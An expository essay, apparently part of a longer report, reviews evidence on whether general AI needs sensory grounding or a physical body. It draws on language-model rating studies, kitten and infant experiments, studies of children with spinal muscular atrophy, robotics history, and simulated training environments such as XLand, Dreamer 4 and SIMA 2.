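Two people don't agree perfectly about flowers either, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

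| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worse on the sensory scales than on the general ones. GPT-4 did even worse on the movement scales, though it was the only model to match people on any of them. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for how concrete each word was. They suggest that people may write less about movements than about sights and smells, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

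GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. For each scale, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings followed their ratings for vision, and compared this with how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This link with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini over PaLM. Ratings for touch improved along with those for vision, perhaps because a picture of a hedgehog suggests how it would feel.

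But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has not published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, did about as well as GPT-4. They present this as support for their main conclusion, that models still struggle with the senses and movement. Because DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, the result also weakens the case that GPT-4 needed images to do so well.

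### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on the same words with models from 2026. The closest study is *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), in which 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. Five scales cover colour, shape, sound, touch, and taste or smell, and one covers the person's own movement. The table gives some of the correlations between the models' ratings and human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is no relation.

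| Model | Trained on images? | Five sensory scales | Own movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −0.16 | 0.53 |

The sensory gap has mostly closed for the best models. Qwen3 8B gets close to them without images, and it does far better than Qwen3-VL 8B, a similarly sized model from the same developer that does take images. The larger Llama model also does far better than the smaller one, though both learned from text. So a good enough text-only model can reproduce people's sensory ratings, and images don't guarantee that a model will. But the published human ratings may have been in the newer models' training data, which would inflate their scores. To avoid this problem, *Chinese sensorimotor and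 embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses simple statistics of how words occur together instead of a large language model.

Movement is still a weak point, but Gemini 3 Flash does worse on it than the small Llama model, and the highest score, 0.69, belongs to Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model. If the lack of a body were the cause, all the models should do about equally badly. The more capable models may just be interpreting the question differently, and a single scale can't rule that out.

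It is also unclear how close the models are to people overall. The best model's average correlation across the 14 scales was 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues give two different figures, 0.89 and 0.78, for the human ceiling, which is the highest correlation one could expect given how much people disagree. If the ceiling is 0.78, the best model is almost as good as possible.

The models did much worse when nobody told them what to rate. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four things that came to mind, a task earlier researchers had given people. For "sympathy", the example in the instructions, these might be "hug, friends, joy, sun". The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and inner states, social situations, and purely verbal associations. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with a human ceiling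 of about 0.97, and larger models did no better than small ones. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less.

Part of this gap may come from translation, since the original volunteers answered in German and the models in English. But a second experiment, based on an English study, gave a similar result, with a best score of 0.36 against a ceiling of 0.91. The models can evidently describe sympathy as involving feelings when asked, but they don't bring up feelings first. Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text or larger models will change this. However, developers have not tried very hard to change it, because hardly anyone needs a chatbot to free-associate like a person.

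*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can quickly improve a model's ratings. The researchers started with GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings for vision had almost no relation to people's, even though it accepts images. They trained it on human ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on other words. A measure of how similarly the model and people arrange concepts by sense and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the English ones, and training on the senses alone improved the ratings for movement. However, the ratings improved much less when the researchers taught the model similar information as questions and answers, which suggests that part of what it learned from the human ratings was how to use the rating scale.

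### What a system means and what it can do

These results all measure what a system can do. Gemini's score of 0.89 does not show that it means anything by "velvet", and Searle would say the same of a score of 1. A low score would not show that it means nothing, either, since a blind person who thinks cows are larger than bears still means bears by "bears". Blind and sighted people can also give the same answers while different things go on in their brains, so philosophers can still argue about whether they mean the same thing by "red". According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, sighted people's brains encode the similarity of colours in visual areas, and blind people's in areas related to language.

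Most definitions of AGI are based on performance, so Searle's argument can't show that a machine will fall short of AGI. It bears instead on whether such a machine would understand anything. Harnad and Bender and Koller make claims that are easier to test, because they expect a lack of grounding to affect performance eventually. On colour and the other senses, the evidence now goes mostly against them. Even on movement, the evidence supports them less than it supports their critics. Models still do poorly there, but the tests are few and hard to interpret.

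Some tasks need perception, whether or not meaning does. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that an agent whose symbols are not connected to the shared world could not be a witness in court. But a witness to an accident has to have seen it, and a system that watched through a camera would meet that requirement without resolving the disagreement between Searle and Harnad about meaning.

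The rating studies also test only a small part of what people do with their senses. Rating "lemon" as strongly linked to taste shows that a model has learned something about people, but not that it could tell from an unfamiliar recipe that the sauce will be too sour. Researchers could test this ability by having models predict the faults of new recipes, then cooking the dishes and asking people to taste them.

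## Does moving and acting in a physical body make a mind more capable?

Every creature that people agree is generally intelligent has a body that moves and acts. Many researchers take this as a reason to think that AGI will need one too. A body lets its owner change things and find out what happens, as well as see and hear, so studies of blindness or of training on images cover only part of the question. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of kittens, children who have never been able to crawl, brains and robots.

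### An argument from every known case

Fellous and colleagues point out that all the agreed examples of intelligence have bodies, and argue that evolution connects the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to the more advanced behaviour of people. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) also write, in *A Call for Embodied AI*, that all known forms of intelligence are embodied. Raghavachary writes in *The Embodied Intelligent Elephant in the Room* that "in nature, there are no brains without bodies".

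Every known general intelligence has a body, but this is hardly evidence that a body is necessary, because we would expect to see it whether or not one is. Evolution produced all of these minds, and it works only on organisms, which need bodies to feed and reproduce. Only minds produced by something other than evolution, namely machines, could give us a reason to prefer one view to the other.

The point about evolution is more helpful because it suggests how a body could matter. If human reasoning grew out of the control of movement, it may still depend on that control. But an ability can become independent of its origins. Writing began largely as a way of keeping accounts of grain and livestock, and people can now write novels without knowing how to keep accounts.

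Paolo and colleagues count as embodied anything that can perceive, interact with and learn from its environment, such as a router that learns to manage traffic in a telecommunications network. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because the recommendation systems learn from how each user responds. On their account, a language model that learned continually from its user would be an embodied agent in a world of symbols. Their paper therefore supports learning through interaction, which a program can do without arms or legs.

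Fellous and colleagues also suggest that embodiment may be what turns "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, into "actual" general intelligence. If the two kinds perform equally well, the difference between them doesn't matter under most definitions of AGI. If they don't, someone should be able to name a task on which they perform differently.

### What a robot would prove

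Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, reach the same conclusion without relying on known cases. One of their arguments is that a general-purpose robot needs to understand its body and surroundings. They admit that this is their least interesting argument, and someone who defines AGI by cognitive tasks can accept it and still hold that AGI doesn't need a robot.

They also argue that planning depends on physical facts, because a planner can't tell whether a route is feasible without knowing the headroom and how much weight the floor will bear. That's true, but an architect can get both from drawings of a building she has never entered. Their banana example is better. They say that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade. This shows that somebody had to eat such a banana, but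 not that the system giving the advice had to.

Tan and Jaiswal's main argument is about persuasion. Since nobody agrees on a test for AGI, they expect most discerning researchers to accept a claim only after a system has run a robot successfully in uncontrolled, real surroundings for a long time. The real world is harder than a game because it is unpredictable, never repeats exactly and keeps changing while the system decides what to do. They may be right about what would convince people. But a robot test wouldn't show whether the system needed a body to become capable, just as a driving test requires a car but doesn't show how the candidate learned to drive.

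The forum post *embodiment is indispensable for agi* asks whether an AI trained only on images and language could work the joints of any robot as well as a human operator could, or direct a chef the way the rat does in the film *Ratatouille*. Such a system would pass Tan and Jaiswal's test, and although it would need a body to demonstrate the ability, it would have acquired the ability without one.

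### The kitten in the gondola

Su and colleagues suspected that video models do badly at physics because they lack a child's knowledge of which changes in her view she caused. Richard Held and Alan Hein had tested a similar idea on kittens in 1963, and people who think AI needs a body still cite their experiment.

Held and Hein reared ten pairs of kittens, most of them in darkness until they were strong enough to take part. They then put each pair in a striped, lighted cylinder for three hours a day. A post in the middle held a bar across it, like a small carousel. One kitten wore a harness at one end of the bar and could walk around, while the other sat in a gondola at the opposite end. Chains and pulleys moved the gondola whenever the walking kitten turned or moved forward. Both kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled how the view changed.

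The researchers then tested whether the kittens could guide their movements by sight. They lowered each kitten towards a table to see whether it would stretch out its paws before touching the edge. They also put it on a visual cliff, a bridge across a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens reached for the table and always stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens didn't reach, and they stepped down on either side about equally often. Their eyes still followed moving objects, and they put out their paws normally when something touched them, so they weren't blind or lame.

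Held and Hein later let the passive kittens run around in a lighted room for 48 hours, and the kittens then passed the tests. Paolo and colleagues leave this out when they describe the experiment as showing the vital role of embodied interaction in cognitive development. The recovery supports Held and Hein's view that the kittens needed to move, but it also shows that the earlier lack of free movement did no lasting damage.

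A later experiment by Hein and colleagues ruled out timidity or inactivity as the reason passive kittens did poorly. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. On the visual cliff, the kittens succeeded with the eye they had used while walking but failed with the other.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues asked whether the passive kittens had just been bored. In their study, some kittens that couldn't walk around watched toy cars, while others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one, but kittens with similar exposure to light and less to interest them did not. Walk's team concluded that attention probably mattered more than walking.

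Held's experiments on adults met similar objections. He had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. People who drove the wheelchair themselves didn't adapt either, so controlling their own movement was not enough. However, several other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and some people adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s the usual view was that moving oneself helps because it provides useful information, but isn't essential.

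The most important point for AGI is that both kittens had bodies. Held and Hein varied which kitten controlled the movement, so their result supports giving a learner control over what it sees next, which a simulated body could also provide. The kittens also learned where to put their feet, which is very different from learning to reason.

### Babies who crawl

Crawling changes, or at least accompanies a change in, how babies think about space. In the A-not-B task, a baby finds a toy several times in place A and then watches someone hide it in place B. Young babies keep searching in A. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reports that babies of eight and a half months who could crawl, or had moved about in a baby-walker, did better than others of the same age. Babies with less than four weeks' practice moving had no advantage. In another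 study, nine-month-olds who crawled could tell a rotated object from its mirror image, while those who didn't crawl showed no sign of noticing the difference.

These are correlations, and babies whose brains mature faster may be better at both crawling and searching. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In *Robotic Assisted Locomotor Experience Leads to Enhanced Attention*, Whisman-Woodard, Gary and Lachovizer studied five-month-olds who couldn't crawl. Each baby came to 12 play sessions over two months. Babies randomly assigned to one group could travel to the toys on a robotic device they controlled, and the others had the toys within reach. The researchers reported better attention at seven months in the babies who had travelled. In *Effects of Independent Locomotion on Attentional Behavior in Infants*, Muscalu, Pena-Shaff and colleagues (2017) also found that travelling on a robotic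 device changed how long babies looked at things. Walk had thought attention was what mattered in the kittens.

The advantage of early movement may not last. Oudgenoeg-Paz's laboratory found that children who walked earlier used more spatial language at 32 months, but the age at which they reached such milestones did not predict their spatial memory at four and six. How much they explored, for example by playing with blocks, did predict it. Another group found a link between early movement and visual memory in adulthood, so the question is still open.

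### Children who have never crawled

If spatial thinking requires moving around, children who have never been able to do so should struggle with it. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that kills the nerve cells driving the muscles, provide a better test of this than children with cerebral palsy, which also causes severe motor impairment but results from brain damage. One study of cerebral palsy, cited in *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, found that 35.7 per cent of patients aged 2 to 18 understood no communication. In such a group, researchers cannot separate the effects of not moving from those of the brain damage.

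Children with type 2 of the disease can sit but not crawl or walk. In three experiments, Rivière and colleagues compared such children, aged about two to three, with healthy children of the same age. The children with the disease had never driven a motorised wheelchair either.

| Task | Children with the disease | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a toy under one of several cups after the tray has turned by 180 degrees | 12 | No difference |
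| Find a toy after someone has moved it out of sight between three hiding places | 14 | Better than healthy children |
| Understand and use words such as "in front of" and "behind" | 12 | Equal at understanding, better at using |

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving oneself around is neither necessary nor sufficient for these skills. They suggest that the children might compensate by watching more carefully than other children do, and by getting practice in saying exactly where things are, since they have to get adults to fetch and move things for them. A child who says "behind the box" and sees her father reach there has used his arm to act on the world and has observed the result.

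Type 1 is more severe. These children never sit unaided, and many can't speak. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, tested 22 of them, aged 3 to 11, on a children's version of Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that Hendrycks and colleagues also use to test AI systems. The examiner pointed to the six possible answers one at a time, and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary with an eyebrow or eye movement. The children's median IQ was 120, and the most severely affected did as well as the others. The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, could not speak and scored 4 or less out of 64 on a movement test, but both had an IQ of 110. Thirteen of the children also completed a grammar test, and their median score was exactly average.

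An IQ of 120 probably overstates how well such children do in general. Zappa and colleagues compared the children with published norms instead of a control group, and children who couldn't signal yes or no could not take part. An examiner who knows the answer may also give it away by unintentionally pausing over it. But these problems would have to be very large to hide a serious general impairment.

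Other results are less favourable. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine studies, of which three reported normal performance, three reported above-average performance in some respects, and three reported below-average performance. The low results came mostly from studies that included more children with type 1. In one, 12 children with type 1 matched pairs of pictures, letters or numbers by looking at them while a camera tracked their eyes. They matched identical pictures as accurately as healthy children but did worse on the three harder tasks, perhaps partly because some weren't used to the equipment. Another low result came from interviews with parents and carers about everyday independence, and the third came from a group of eight patients, only three of whom had the disease. *Cognitive impairment in children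 with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* adds two individual cases of impairment. In its severest form, the disease itself may affect the brain, in which case these children resemble those with cerebral palsy more than researchers had assumed.

Hand skill may matter more than whole-body movement. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 toddlers with type 1 who had received the new drug and gene treatments. Hand skill correlated strongly with cognitive scores (0.65) and language scores (0.75), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Whole-body strength and movement had no significant relation to the cognitive scores. Handling objects may help toddlers think, as theories of embodied cognition predict. But many test items for toddlers require them to handle things, so a child with weak hands can lose points on a puzzle she understands. The disease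 could also affect both hands and thinking. Zappa's test avoids the first problem because it needs only a yes or no.

These studies count against the view that a mind has to crawl, walk or build things to learn to reason about space. But the children all had bodies. They could see, hear and feel, they got hungry, and people carried them from room to room. The studies therefore leave open whether a mind has to perceive a physical world or get a response from it. Like the passive kittens, the children were carried around, but they could tell the people carrying them where to go.

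### Do people understand "kick" with their legs?

Brain research seemed to offer more direct evidence that the body is part of understanding. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Each kind of word activated motor areas at or near those active when the readers moved their tongue, fingers or feet, respectively. A year later, Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain's arm or leg area. People recognised arm words faster than leg words when the pulse went to the arm area, and leg words faster when it went to the leg area.

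Some researchers concluded that understanding "kick" partly consists of faintly rehearsing a kick. In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza replied that the motor activity could be a side effect. A reader might understand the word first, and activity might then spread from the concept to the motor areas connected to it. They compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but didn't need to salivate to recognise it. The experiments with magnetic pulses don't rule this out, since activity could also spread from the leg area to the concept.

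Patients are more informative, because they show what happens when the motor system fails. Some people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement that follows brain damage, can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and say what it is for. Someone who has hammered a lot of nails knows things about hammers that other people don't, and Mahon and Caramazza accept that movement enriches a concept in this way. But they deny that the concept disappears without movement.

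Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza later tested five people born without arms or with very short ones. In eight experiments, these people recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements about as well as anyone else, though they could never have rehearsed those movements themselves. Five people is a small group, but if rehearsal were necessary, all of them should have had trouble. The result also weakens the suggestion that language models rate movement words poorly because they have no limbs.

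### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks of MIT tried to build intelligence by starting with the body. In the 1980s most experimental robots used their cameras to make an internal map, planned a route on it, and then moved. This was slow, and the plan failed if someone shifted a chair. Brooks gave his robots layers of control, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer moved the robot away from anything close, and the next made it wander. A higher layer sent it towards places that looked interesting, and could override the layers below. No part of the robot held a complete picture of the room. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot should keep looking at it.

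This worked well for simple behaviour. The six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground, and Herbert collected empty drinks cans from the laboratory's offices. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), Brooks argued that an elephant is intelligent even though it can't play chess, and that AI researchers had spent too long on chess. But a robot that only responds to what it senses now can't plan for something out of sight, such as a visitor coming on Thursday.

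Brooks then tried to get much closer to human intelligence with Cog, a robot with a head, arms and a torso that he and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed in 1993. They thought that human-level intelligence requires experience of dealing with people, as infants have, and that people would treat a robot more like a person if it looked and responded like one. Cog's tasks included learning how its movements changed what it sensed, much as the active kittens did. Marvin Minsky, also at MIT, thought the team should have simulated the robot instead of building it, because he regarded robotics as a software problem.

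Development had stopped by 2003, and Cog is now in the MIT museum. It never came near a child's abilities, so a body and human company were not enough. But Cog had neither today's learning methods nor anything like a child's years of constant experience, so its failure doesn't show that the approach was wrong.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems hard because people aren't very good at it.

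Tan and Jaiswal take the paradox as support for their view. They point out that GPT-4 did very well on law exams that most people would fail, while billions of people get around and find food every day without trouble. They are right that everyday competence is a demanding standard. But the paradox is a problem for the view that abstract reasoning has to be built on physical skill. If that were so, machines should have learned to clear a table before they learned law. They learned law first, though with the help of text written by people who had those physical skills.

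### What robots gain from language models

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows how they work. The developers took a model trained on pictures and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of people operating robot arms. They divided the range of each part of a movement, such as how far to go left or how much to close the gripper, into 256 numbered steps. The model could then produce a movement the way it produces a sentence, as a short string of tokens. The robot carried out the movement and took a new picture, which the model used to produce the next movement.

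Knowledge that RT-2's starting model had gained without a body made the robot better at acting. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, which had not started from such a model. RT-2 could also pick out a rock when asked for an improvised hammer, although the robot recordings contained no such request.

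A 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, π0.5, also learned from other kinds of data. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of its training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest included web data and recordings of other kinds of robot.

If bodies make minds more capable, training on robot data should also improve abilities that aren't physical, such as planning a budget or spotting a flaw in an argument. Google's PaLM-E, also from 2023, allows a partial check, because its developers compared language models before and after training them on images and robot data. Instead of improving, the smallest version lost about 87 per cent of its performance at generating language, and the largest lost about 4 per cent. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, which the largest version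 mostly avoided. But robot data made up only about 9 per cent of the training mixture, which may have been too little to help, and the losses may have had little to do with it.

A fair test would use three copies of one model. The first would train on what a robot saw and did, the second on the same video without the record of the robot's actions, and the third on an equal amount of ordinary text and images. All three would keep practising their old skills so that forgetting didn't distort the comparison. If the first copy did better only at physical tasks, such as judging whether a stack of plates will fall, the test would show that physical experience is a good way to learn about physical things, which few people doubt. If it also got better at nonphysical tasks, such as planning a budget, that would support giving AGI a body much more strongly than any argument from kittens or elephants.

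### A robot still needs a memory

A robot that could act well would still need to remember what had happened to it. In *Learning to Live*, AgiBot's Yuanzheng research team (2026) want a robot to know a building better on its hundredth day than on its first. Their system, LIFE, has separate parts for noticing, remembering and learning new methods, because a camera and arms don't provide these abilities.

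The system detects events with a small model called RoboBeats, which scores one image a second for whether a condition holds, such as "someone opens a door". An event counts as started when the score reaches 0.5 and as over only when it falls below 0.3, so that the detection doesn't keep switching on and off when the picture is unclear. RoboBeats also detects anything new. A day produces 86,400 images, most of them of an empty corridor, and the model selects the few worth keeping.

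LIFE stores these as ordinary files, with the time, the place if known, and notes on the people and objects in them. It also keeps the pictures, because nobody can know what a later question will be about. If someone asks for "my bottle", the robot can look up who used which bottle and where it last saw the right one. When its existing tools can't answer a question, LIFE writes a program that can, checks it, and adds it to those tools.

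With the same storage limit, RoboBeats kept more useful evidence for later questions than a system that saved images at regular intervals. In a small test of the whole system, the researchers played back 24 hours of video recorded by a real robot, and LIFE built a memory from it and answered everyday questions.

LIFE built that memory from a recording, so it didn't need to control the robot. It stores what it learns in files and tools, much as a software agent stores its experience in notes. A second robot of the same kind, given copies of those files and tools, could find the bottle on its first day in the building.

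## Can virtual environments supply the experience that cognitive skills need?

If a learner needs a body mainly to act and see what happens, a simulated body might work as well as a real one. Minsky thought the Cog team should have simulated their robot. Fellous and colleagues, who think general intelligence needs embodiment, recommend building lifelike bodies and physically realistic worlds in software. Virtual practice is cheap and safe, and a computer can run thousands of copies at once. However, skills an agent learns in a simulated kitchen are of little use unless they also work in other kitchens.

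### A definition that leaves out the physical world

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of:

- states *s*, each a complete description of the world at one moment
- actions *a* that the agent can take
- T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- Z(*o* | *s*), the probability that the agent observes *o* in state *s*
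- R(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*

At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action on the basis of everything it has observed and done so far, and gets a reward. The world then moves to a new state. Training searches for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that later rewards count for a little less.

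For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state includes the positions of the furniture and dust, an observation is a camera image, an action sets the wheel speed, and the reward is the amount of dust it picks up. For an agent that repairs software, the state is the contents of a computer, an observation is the text on the screen, an action is a command, and the reward is 1 if the repaired program passes its tests. The definition fits both because it doesn't specify what states consist of.

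An agent can learn only from its history of observations, actions and rewards. If a simulated kitchen gave the same observations and rewards as a real one, with the same probabilities, after every possible sequence of actions, no agent could tell the two apart, and any agent would learn exactly as much in either. Someone who thinks AGI needs a physical body can accept this and still deny that any simulation will come close enough. The disagreement is then about how closely T, Z and R in the simulations people can build can match those of the real world.

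### What produces the next state

| Environment | What produces the next state | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded simulator | Rules that programmers wrote | Go programs, physics engines | Contains only what somebody thought to program |
| Learned simulator | A neural network that predicts what comes next, based on recordings | Google DeepMind's Genie 3 | Drifts, and invents things |
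| Digital workplace | Ordinary software | Browsers, spreadsheets, code repositories | Covers only work on a computer |

A digital workplace can be real rather than simulated. If an agent runs a program and it crashes, the crash is real, and if the agent writes to a customer, a real person may answer. But developers mostly train agents on copies of websites and programs, because an agent learning by trial and error on an airline's real website could make thousands of unwanted bookings.

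### Learning to experiment in XLand

In the original version of XLand, a coded simulator from DeepMind, each task combines a game, a landscape and sometimes other players (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team later added rules that the agent may have to discover (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. These elements can be combined into more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

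The team's agent, AdA, sees the world from a first-person view and gets a reward only when it meets the goal. Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, then the world resets and AdA keeps its memory. If the goal requires a purple cube and AdA doesn't know the rule for making one, it can spend its first attempt bringing objects together to see what happens, then go straight to the right pair in the next. Training covers whole series of attempts, so it rewards early experiments that lead to success later. After training, AdA's weights stay fixed and it adapts through memory alone.

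Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from. The training program therefore compares AdA's score on each task with the score of a player who does nothing, and uses the task only if the comparison suggests AdA can make progress. A second method keeps an archive of the tasks on which AdA seems to have the most left to learn.

After training, AdA took minutes to adapt to hand-designed tasks it had not trained on, about as long as practised human players. All the tasks took place in XLand, so AdA had learned to cope with new rules, goals and layouts but not with a different sort of world. It had no text or recordings of people to learn from, so the habit of trying things out to see what they do can evidently come from simulated practice alone.

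### Dreamer 4 and the diamonds

Minecraft is a harder test because its tasks take much longer. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then do the same with iron. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an AI system called Dreamer had already found diamonds without human examples, but it had up to 100 million steps of practice in the game. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play. A robot learning by trial and error for that long would break many objects. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore gave a later version, Dreamer 4, no access to the game during training. It had only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including the actions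 they took.

1. A network learned to predict the next frame of video from earlier frames and the player's action, which made it a learned simulator of Minecraft.
2. The researchers extended the network so that it also imitated the players and predicted when they would complete a task, such as mining iron.
3. The agent practised inside the simulator. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose actions, the network generated the results, and the training algorithm favoured actions that led to more predicted reward.

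The researchers then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new, randomly generated world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes and an iron one in 29 per cent, and got a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent based on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent.

Success in seven episodes out of a thousand is poor by human standards. The researchers also supplied the overall plan, as a fixed sequence of prompts that led the agent from one sub-task to the next. But practice in the learned simulator produced more skill than imitation did, especially on the harder steps, and the skill carried over to the real game, including new landscapes.

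Dreamer 4 is also relevant to Su and colleagues' idea that video models lack a child's knowledge of her own movements. When Hafner and colleagues kept the record of actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the simulator predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with the full record, scoring 85 per cent as high on one measure and equally high on another. In a second experiment, it had action records only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It still did about three-quarters as well as the full version in two realms unlike that landscape, which it had seen only in video without action records. Given plenty of video, a simulator can therefore learn much about the effects of actions from a few action records, at least in a game with simple physics.

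### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team, the agent started as a small version of the company's Gemini model. The team trained it to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as crafting an axe.

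Before this training, the small version of Gemini succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time on tasks in ten environments, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent, even after the team had worked on the instructions. SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players in these environments. Knowing a lot about the world from text and pictures was therefore not enough for acting in it, though part of the difficulty may have been that Gemini was not used to issuing keystrokes.

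The team kept two games out of SIMA 2's training. The agent completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, and some non-trivial tasks in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19 per cent of their first attempts in Minecraft and 32 per cent in ASKA. The team warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent explored badly. People also stopped being beginners within two or three tasks.

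The researchers also put SIMA 2 into photorealistic places generated by Genie 3, a learned simulator that makes a new world from a description or picture. SIMA 2 found its way to landmarks there, although it had trained only in games and research simulators. The team gives examples of this but no success rates. Genie 3's worlds also allow only a few things to go wrong, because a user can only move the camera and press one general "interact" button, as Hafner and colleagues note.

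In ASKA, SIMA 2 improved without further human examples. One copy of Gemini suggested tasks, and another watched video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2's scores eventually rose above 50, the mark for success, and sometimes exceeded those of human players. Using a model to score attempts partly solves the problem of what to reward when no program can check the result. But the method depends on accurate scores, and it is easier to judge whether an avatar has put out a campfire than whether an interview is dull.

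SIMA 2's reasoning scores fell after it was trained in virtual worlds, whereas one might hope for them to rise if virtual experience built general intelligence. The losses were 8 per cent of the original model's score in programming, 15 per cent in mathematics and 20 per cent in science. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, which is fair for an agent built to play games. Forgetting may have hidden some benefit to reasoning, but nobody has found one yet, just as nobody has found one from PaLM-E's robot data.

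### Environments for language-model agents

Companies train office and programming agents in plainer environments. A typical one contains a copy of software in a known starting state, an instruction, a set of tools and a program that checks the result. For a programming task, the starting state might be a real code repository just before somebody fixed a bug, and the checker runs tests that failed before that fix and passed after it.

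In a common training method, the model attempts the same task many times and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, as AdA's developers did.

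The leading companies publish little about their environments. The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its V3.2 model in December 2025. It trained the model on about 85,000 tasks, most of them in programming and web search. For more general work, an AI agent wrote 1,827 environments, each with its own data, tools and checking program. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, is to plan a three-day trip in which the restaurant budget depends on the price of the hotel.

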